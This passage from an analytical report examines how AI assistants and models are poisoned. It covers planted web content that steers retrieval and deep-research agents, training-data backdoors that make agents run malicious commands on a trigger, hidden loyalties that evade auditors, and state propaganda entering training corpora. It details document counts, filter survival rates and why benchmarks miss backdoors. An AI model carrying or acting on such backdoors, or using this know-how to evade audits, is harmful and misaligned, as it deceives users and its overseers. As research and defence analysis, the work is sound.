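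Sceptical questions reduced the attacks' success rate only slightly, and the assistants attached a warning to just 26.8% of the planted content they used. However, every question included the term that the attacker had planted or exploited. A parent who asks whether "Ulvexa", an invented supplement, is safe for children may get the attacker's page. But the attacker first has to get people to ask about Ulvexa, because a question about children's supplements in general probably won't bring up that page.

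An attacker can avoid this problem by adding content to pages that assistants already read. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, a team at Cornell Tech studied agents that run many searches and write a long report. The searches vary, but they often lead to the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for every question in a set of 11 product comparisons.

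The team simulated the attack by changing search results before they reached three open-source agents, so nothing false went online. In one run, they added a sentence praising Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, to the search summary of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report on Mexican restaurants near the city then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended". Across 176 questions on 11 topics, adding about 13 words to one page got an invented name into 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the agent.

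The manipulation didn't work on every topic. For weight-loss supplements, none of the agents retrieved the page the team had chosen. For cryptocurrency investments, one agent saw the planted text but never mentioned the invented coin. In a later test with 460 questions about little-studied supplements, an agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit said people were already trying this on them.

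It's unclear how far these results apply to commercial products, because those products rely on user-written pages to very different degrees. The Cornell team found that such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini's research agent and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that only 18 of 4,932 citations from two OpenAI models pointed to Reddit. Among the 396,188 citations counted in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 64% of ChatGPT's went to the websites of the providers users were asking about, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. A planted Reddit comment therefore seems much more likely to reach a Gemini user than a ChatGPT user.

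A subtler technique changes what an agent searches for. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in an offline collection of pages about invented products. A bait page presented a made-up measurement called TLSI as important when choosing a portable power station. After reading it, the model Kimi-K3 searched for TLSI, found a planted laboratory report, and ranked the attacker's product first, although the product didn't lead on any of the four ordinary criteria. The bait page never mentioned the product, so a search for client names, like the one that uncovered the Chinese network, would have missed that page but could still have found the laboratory report.

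Some planted facts are not commercial. ThePrint describes an experiment in which a researcher posted two papers about an eye disease she had invented. One included the words "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, by mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", and Perplexity was giving its prevalence as one in 90,000.

### Did any of it reach the models themselves?

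Seven of these nine cases concern retrieval and one concerns memory. The remaining case, the invented eye disease, most likely spread through retrieval too. None of them shows that planted text changed a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a backdoor would have to alter.

| Case | Entry point | Could the model's weights be responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network of paid articles (Tang and colleagues) | Retrieval | Possibly, for some answers |
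| "Summarize with AI" buttons (Microsoft) | Memory | No, the note is in the user's account |
| Hot-dog page (Germain) | Retrieval | No, it took only a day |
| Invented concept and product (Liu and colleagues) | Retrieval | No, citations began within days |
| 56 data voids (Guerra and colleagues) | Retrieval | Very unlikely, the assistants almost always linked to the new page |
| Edited search results (*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*) | Retrieval | No, the text never went online |
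| Made-up measurement (*Security of Deep Research Agents*) | Retrieval | No, the products existed only in the test |
| Hidden text about cameras (Nestaas and colleagues) | Retrieval | No, the rate rose when the researchers added the text |
| Invented eye disease (ThePrint) | Probably retrieval | Unlikely within weeks, possible for later models |

This is weak evidence that marketing stays out of the model's weights. Liu et al. and Guerra et al. explicitly excluded training data from their studies, and an experiment that lasts a few weeks ends before a developer could train and release a new model.

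The Chinese network is the most plausible case of an effect on model weights. Its articles go back to 2019, so crawlers have had years to collect them. When no cited page mentioned the client, assistants still named it in 15% of answers. They might have learned the name in training or read it on a page they didn't cite, and some of the brands are well known anyway. In separate work, researchers found paid press releases among the text a model had memorized in training, which suggests that promotional writing can be absorbed into a model's weights.

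Marketers also have a reason to want their content in training data. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, GPT-5 searched the web for only 20% of requests for advice when searching was optional. A page written for retrieval could not influence the other 80% of answers.

The network has published enough text. If a developer's training set included one in a thousand of the network's articles, it would contain about 466, nearly twice the 250 documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because those 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while the network promotes hundreds of brands and uses no trigger. A developer could look for an effect by turning off web search, asking about the network's clients, and comparing the answers of models trained before and after a campaign began. None of the nine studies and experiments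 included that test.

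## How little data does a backdoor need?

Until 2025, researchers usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, and noted that this share amounts to a billion tokens for every trillion the developer uses. If attackers need a fixed share, they have to write more text as the training set grows, which gives large developers some protection. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether the share or the number of planted documents mattered.

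Souly and colleagues separated the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much clean text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

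The planted documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 makes the text noticeably worse. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

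### Why a fixed number matters

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The attack worked on both the smallest model, where these made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (one in about 29,000), and the largest, where they made up 0.00016% (one in about 620,000).

If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, an attacker who needed 250 for the smallest model would also need 250 for the largest. If their share of the training data mattered instead, she would need about 5,400 for the largest model and about 208,000 for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. The 10-trillion-token case extrapolates far beyond the experiment, but it shows why the result is worrying. A developer who collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to publish without diluting the effect of her documents.

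Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the dilution. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-parameter model needed about the same number of planted documents whether it trained on 6 billion tokens or 24 billion. The trigger's absence from ordinary text may also matter, because it means extra clean data contains nothing that contradicts what the planted documents teach.

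The pattern held for two other behaviours. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many planted examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

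$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of fine-tuning examples and $b$ is the number planted. According to the formula, reaching 80% takes about 30 planted examples out of 1,000, and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the weak dependence on $n$ is more reliable than the exact numbers.

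### Changing an opinion

Text that favours Boeing or Airbus has to compete with the large amount of other training data about both companies, whereas there is almost none about an invented trigger.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. At a poison rate of 0.001%, or about 520,000 planted tokens, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) did so in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. This modest shift took somewhat more planted text than Souly and colleagues needed for a reliable backdoor.

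Fine-tuning the model on clean instructions then removed most of the tilt. Afterward, the poisoned model preferred the company in 53.6% of comparisons, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. Planting 100 times as much text raised the poisoned model's figure only to 54.0%.

The number of planted tokens may matter more than their share for opinions too, at least before fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues report shares, but two of their results are similar when the shares are converted into token counts. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted a 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 percentage points, and about 284,000 shifted a 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, although their share was only a tenth as large. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and other pairs of results match less closely.

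For false facts, *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that at every model size tested, further training on data with a higher share of false statements changed more of the model's answers from correct to false. This fits the idea that planted claims compete with true ones, though a higher share usually also means more false statements in total.

An attack meant to shift a model's opinion also has no obvious threshold for success. A shift of two percentage points would be a failure for a backdoor, but a company might happily pay for it if it applied to everyone who asked about its products. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many articles a bicycle brand would need to get into a training set.

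### Backdoors in agents

Making an agent run a malicious command is closer to what a serious attacker would want. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data, first fine-tuning them on instructions and command-line tasks, then training them on human preferences about safety, and finally using reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

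They tested two kinds of trigger, one that occurs naturally in the target's own requests and one that the attacker has to insert into something the agent reads. At a poison rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, the largest model's final success rates in 32 tries were 92.7% with the natural trigger and 10.5% with the inserted one. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%.

The gap between these two ways of counting shows that some prompts, or some training runs, were much more vulnerable than others. If every try with the inserted trigger had the same independent 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed at least once with probability

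$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{32} \approx 0.44$$

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated. With the natural trigger, final success rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training run.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor, and at first made it more visible. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 30.2% right after pretraining, before the model had learned the format of a conversation. The rate rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and barely changed in the next two stages. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated how often the backdoor worked.

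Success fell steeply with less planted text. At a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the largest model still wrote the command for 1.4% of prompts with the inserted trigger, or about 14 out of 1,000. This result comes from a single training run. A run with 20 times as much planted text scored 0.8%, so the difference is probably random variation. Neither model wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

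Hu and colleagues also did five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, and the success rate was zero each time. This doesn't directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because Hu's documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as Souly's 250. The four runs with 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison, and the highest success rate among them was only the 1.4% mentioned above.

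| Planted behaviour | Planted text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 100 documents, about 170,000 tokens | Failed at every model size |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Worked at every model size |
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | About 520,000 tokens | Up 11.2 points, or 2.3 after fine-tuning |
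| Malicious command, inserted trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Malicious command, inserted trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 10.5% of prompts in 32 tries |
| Malicious command, natural trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries |

It is unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to make models of every size produce the malicious command. One 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 billion tokens, 10 million of them planted, and the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time with the inserted trigger. For three models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with ten times as much planted text, the success rate averaged 4.0%. Both the number and the share of planted tokens were higher for these three models, so neither predicts their lower rate.

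More complicated behaviours seem to need more data. In the fine-tuning experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), a model learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000 examples, but needed about 60,000 to learn a hidden loyalty that appeared only in certain situations.

### What ordinary testing would see

Developers usually check a new model by comparing its scores on standard benchmarks with those of earlier models. This check would not have revealed the backdoors. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all later training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. Souly and colleagues' German-switching model scored within one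 percentage point of the clean model on each of eight benchmarks.

This is what one would expect if general damage depends on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without planting any particular behaviour, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed

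$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. Suppose for illustration that $a$ is 1. Then a poison rate of 0.00016%, as in Souly and colleagues' largest model, would do about 1/600 of the damage of a 0.1% rate. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than that, so applying their formula here is a stretch. But if it holds, a bigger training set leaves a simple backdoor intact while shrinking the side effects that might have given it away.

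On tasks without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' finished agents also rarely wrote the malicious command, doing so in at most 0.06% of responses. A tester who inspected 10,000 responses for dangerous commands might find up to six. Benchmark scores would not reveal these commands, because the scores only record whether an answer was right.

Guessing the trigger approximately doesn't help much either. Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking phrases on their German-switching model, and some worked just after the poisoning. Further clean training quickly taught the model to ignore them, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. Testers who know more about the attack don't necessarily do better. Lamerton and Roger gave automated and scripted auditors the situation that activated their model's hidden loyalty, but the auditors still couldn't find the loyalty unless they also knew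 whom the model favoured. A separate check of the training data did find planted examples.

### From the web to the training set

Souly and colleagues' experiment used 250 documents, and the commercial network that Tang and colleagues mapped published nearly 1,900 times as many articles. An attacker with a small fraction of an agency's capacity could easily write enough. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers worked on the experiment, argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any chosen page into a training set, rather than writing enough pages, because someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

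Souly et al. and Hu et al. put their documents straight into the training data, so no developer had a chance to filter them out. An attacker would therefore have to publish more than 250 documents for the required 250 to survive filtering.

Graf and colleagues estimated how many more for one method, posting comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they replaced the existing comments in their copies of these pages with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the software that extracts a page's text. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the language and quality filters of an open training pipeline. Multiplying the three gives

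$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get planted text into 250 documents. If she tried only pages with comment sections, she would need about 6,300.

Even then she would not have matched the 250-document experiment. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. The estimate could also be too high or too low, because some sites may block automated comments and other developers may filter more or less strictly than this pipeline does.

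Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims that favoured a company. The gibberish backdoor, which needs the fewest documents, is therefore relatively easy to destroy by accident. The documents Hu and colleagues planted read like ordinary technical writing, so they might survive rewriting too, but neither team tested that.

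Placing the planted examples at random is another simplification. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more planted examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update. They suspect that the model has to learn the behaviour over several updates. In fine-tuning, when all the planted examples came first, training on the clean examples that followed reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Developers generally shuffle their pretraining data, which would spread out an attacker's pages. But many now finish pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to selected high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether a backdoor would survive this phase.

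Later training can also remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated their German-switching backdoor by fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English. They did not test their gibberish backdoor against realistic safety training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a gibberish backdoor survived such training, but one meant to unlock harmful answers did not.

Finally, the models these researchers trained from scratch are small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number holds for bigger models or more harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues' success rates rose with every increase in model size without levelling off, which suggests that larger agents would be at least as vulnerable, but this extrapolates from only three sizes.

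## What have states done to AI answers, and can it be told from marketing?

Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents to create a backdoor, and one pro-Kremlin network publishes that many articles in a little over half an hour. But its articles are propaganda, with no trigger or hidden behaviour. Researchers disagree about how often AI assistants repeat the network's claims, and whether they do so because of the network's efforts.

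### A news network with almost no readers

The Pravda network began publishing in April 2022. According to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, the network had about 150 sites by early 2025, targeting 49 countries in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or at least 3.6 million a year. At that rate, it would take the network about seven weeks to match the number of promotional articles that Tang and colleagues attributed to the Chinese agency network.

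Very few people read the network's sites. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while the site of the state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million monthly visits. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

The sites copy their articles from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, and publish them in many languages. One Russian official's claim can therefore appear in French, Czech and Finnish on different sites and look like several independent reports. Blocking the sites doesn't remove the claim, because the original stays online and the network keeps adding domains. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

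The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably engaged in LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models absorb or retrieve it. The main evidence is the network's lack of readers, which has other possible explanations. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders are unlikely to have had chatbots in mind, and sites that only copy articles are presumably cheap to keep running. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone in these circles had the idea, but NewsGuard doesn't identify him as one of the network's operators.

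### Why one audit found a third and another found 5%

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It gave each chatbot every claim as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request for misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 responses, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it, and the rest did neither.

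Even a neutral question could produce a false answer. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots answered yes and cited Pravda articles about a video that a Russian influence operation had staged.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure in their own test that April. They typed 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one four times per chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 responses (5%) supported a false claim.

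Differences in prompts and scoring could explain much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for misinformation, so chatbots that complied with all of these and debunked everything else would have scored 33.3%. In fact, other prompts sometimes produced misinformation too, but NewsGuard doesn't break down its results by type of prompt, so its headline figure is weak evidence of what ordinary users see. NewsGuard also counted responses that repeated a claim with a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only those that confirmed the claim.

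The two audits are much closer on citations, which take less judgement to count. NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 responses (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found references to Pravda sites in 34 of 416 (8%). Only four of the 34 used Pravda to support a false claim. About a third of the others presented it as one source among "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard's rules might have counted some of those responses as misinformation.

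Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids. Ten of their prompts concerned narrow claims, some of which only Pravda sites had covered, such as details about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. These ten prompts produced all 34 citations. The other three concerned claims that major news outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 responses to them cited Pravda. If grooming worked, the researchers argue, Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

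I don't think the data rule out grooming, at least not the kind that works through retrieval.

A network that publishes millions of articles will often be the only source on a subject, and a state that understood this could deliberately choose subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could create a data void deliberately. They doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Riddle, a publication about Russia, argues that the two audits are compatible, since false stories do best on obscure topics until someone rebuts them.

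The sample is also smaller than it looks because each of the 13 prompts accounts for 32 responses. One more prompt that fooled every chatbot would have raised the 5% to about 12%.

### What newer audits found

Later audits used more questions or more recent models, and their results still range from under 10% to about a third.

*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises an audit that Miller led for Demos, a British think tank. The team took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned the foundation. Of 3,000 responses from five models, 16.6% endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the source's status.

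Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to warehouses at the front. OpenAI replied that it had offered this model only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and had since retired it. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, objects that the team asked leading questions about made-up stories, and that a chatbot going along with them one time in six is a modest finding.

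*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, focuses on data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large gave four different kinds of answer in eight attempts, from "there is no evidence" to a flat yes. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Both models repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers, but Claude presented as true 28% of the claims it repeated, compared with 48% for Mistral.

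The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and to collect nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Even when the questions came from the propaganda, fewer than 10% of responses agreed with Kremlin narratives. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

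| Audit | Questions | Responses | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 10 of them on narrow claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 from 5 models | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
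| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 256 from 2 models | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

These results can all be right, because the rate depends so heavily on which questions the auditors choose. Suppose one question in 100 falls in a data void, and an assistant presents a false claim as true in 34% of its answers there and 1% elsewhere. An audit of voids would report 34%, and an audit of typical questions would report

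$$0.01 \times 0.34 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3%. The missing number is how often real people ask about such subjects, which only the AI companies know. Topics differ too. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources in answers about peace talks as in answers about Ukrainian refugees.

Counting citations probably understates how much assistants rely on these sites. GDI's researchers noticed that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing any sources, so they had to work out from the text of its answers which ones it had used.

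GDI also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to show a difference, though one would expect this result if copies of a claim survive on unlisted sites. Assistants don't reliably exclude even the best-known outlets. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders investigation in which most chatbots gave users access to Russian state media under EU sanctions.

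### From the web archive to the model

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looks for signs that propaganda has also entered training data. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

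Pravda makes its pages easy to collect by giving crawlers a sitemap, which is a list of the site's page addresses. Ordinary publishers do the same to get into search results. But DFRLab points out that 40,000 pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion in each monthly release. They matter mostly for subjects on which the archive contains little else.

An archived page may never be used for training, because developers choose which releases to use and then discard most of the pages in them. If the Pravda pages passed language and quality filters at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured, about 2,200 of the 40,000 would remain. The real number could be higher, because these pages are already in English. It could also be lower, because the network republishes other people's articles, and removing duplicates should eliminate many of them.

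To see what had got through, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. DFRLab gave it the opening of a known article and let it continue. Given the start of a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

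The same test failed for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's site Reliable Russian News in 2023, but the researchers couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of the text. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or Llama may have trained on them without memorizing them, because models mostly memorize text that they see many times. So a model may have trained on a text even if it can't reproduce it. When a model does reproduce a text, the test shows that it trained on the text but not where it saw it. Llama could have learned the RT article from any site that copied it.

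Nobody has run a useful version of this test on Pravda, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has "already" compromised training data therefore rests on RT and on Chinese press releases. DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment as a reason to worry about Pravda. That experiment planted a backdoor and didn't test whether 250 articles could change a model's answers about a war that thousands of newspapers have covered.

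### State media in training data

Ordinary state media have left much clearer traces in training data than covert campaigns have. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a filtered public training corpus, and found 118 million articles from state-owned or state-funded outlets, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets account for 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages from each crawl. The share can be much higher in smaller languages, reaching 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

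Among the English pages from such outlets, the share from those under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Independent publishers told crawlers to stay away, and the number of their pages fell several-fold from late 2024. The number from controlled outlets changed much less, so the rise late in this period doesn't reflect a sudden increase in propaganda publishing. These percentages use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

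Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. When four models could read a country's state media before answering, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments mainly write for foreigners. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so current ones may behave differently.

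The best evidence of an effect on model weights comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. The researchers collected 530,694 articles based on such scripts and 198,872 from an official Communist Party study app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another public training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the documents there, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

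Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed all of those sites would still keep the other 88%. This copying has the same effect as Pravda's republishing, even if nobody planned it.

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web pages and unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates also made its answers more favourable, but less strongly. The original model had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so its answers were probably easier to shift than those of a model trained on more.

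Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese text might be more favourable for reasons unrelated to state control, and the researchers say none of their six studies is decisive alone. But across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

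A bias that appears mainly in Chinese is a little like a backdoor triggered by the language. But nobody chose Chinese as a secret signal, and an auditor can find the bias by asking the same question in two languages. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Governments wrote these articles to persuade people, and developers collected them because they were free and plentiful.

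### Suppliers that serve both states and companies

Glassbridge is a group of connected Chinese public-relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Google's threat intelligence team exposed the network in 2024. According to DFRLab, the websites that carry this state media content also carry press releases paid for by advertisers and others.

DFRLab found many Glassbridge sites in Common Crawl, but the pages it checked contained no article text. The sites use JavaScript to load each article in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl's bot saves only the initial page and doesn't run JavaScript, so it missed the articles. The paid press releases don't need JavaScript, so the bot could collect their text.

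Llama reproduced some of these releases nearly word for word. In one, the state broadcaster CGTN announced a documentary on the 20th anniversary of the Iraq War, timed to coincide with a summit on democracy that the US president was attending. Llama also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from companies' announcements. So a state's message reached a model's weights through an ordinary commercial service, while the disguised articles on the same network failed because of a technical problem that its operators could easily fix. CGTN's release also went out through PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so Llama may not have learned it from a Glassbridge site.

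This gives only limited support to the cover hypothesis. CGTN put its own name on the release, so readers could see who it came from. The commercial material on Glassbridge sites could make them look like harmless advertising to an investigator, but it didn't prevent Google from identifying the network. DFRLab found the commercial releases by starting from Google's attribution, so the case doesn't show that mapping advertising leads investigators to states either.

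Russia uses private contractors too. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The company's "Project 2026" was a plan for a network of imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. The plan is much better evidence of intent than Pravda's lack of readers, but it doesn't show that the sites changed any answers. Without the leaked files, investigators would have had a harder time proving who ordered the sites.

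The techniques do little to distinguish a state from a marketer. Miller's team found links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material at 437 addresses, many of them on sites that reinforced one another, and 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers take all their text. The bicycle network also made one client's message look like many people's opinion, and any business that wants AI assistants to recommend it has a reason to admit their crawlers. The subject is usually a better clue, since a bicycle maker would rarely promote a view on who owns Crimea. But the subject doesn't help when a state promotes something with an ordinary commercial use, such as a documentary, a trade fair or a telecoms company.

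Miller told Nilsson-Julien that someone could easily use GEO companies' skills to work for a state, but that he wasn't accusing the companies of doing so. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that Chinese online shops sell tools that manipulate AI answers, at about $520 to $4,765 for three months. A state could presumably buy one through a front company, and the seller might never know who the customer was.

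The Cipher Brief also gives a reason to doubt the warning hypothesis. Search engines fought spam because it annoyed billions of users and threatened their business, while state propaganda in data voids reaches so few people that an AI company loses little by ignoring it. On this view, a company can tolerate a 5% error rate even if all the errors fall on the subjects a hostile state cares about. This is plausible, but companies have other reasons to act, including sanctions law and bad publicity. The argument applies even more strongly to a backdoor aimed at one organisation, which would affect almost none of a developer's customers until someone discovered it.

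### Have state hackers hidden behind criminals?

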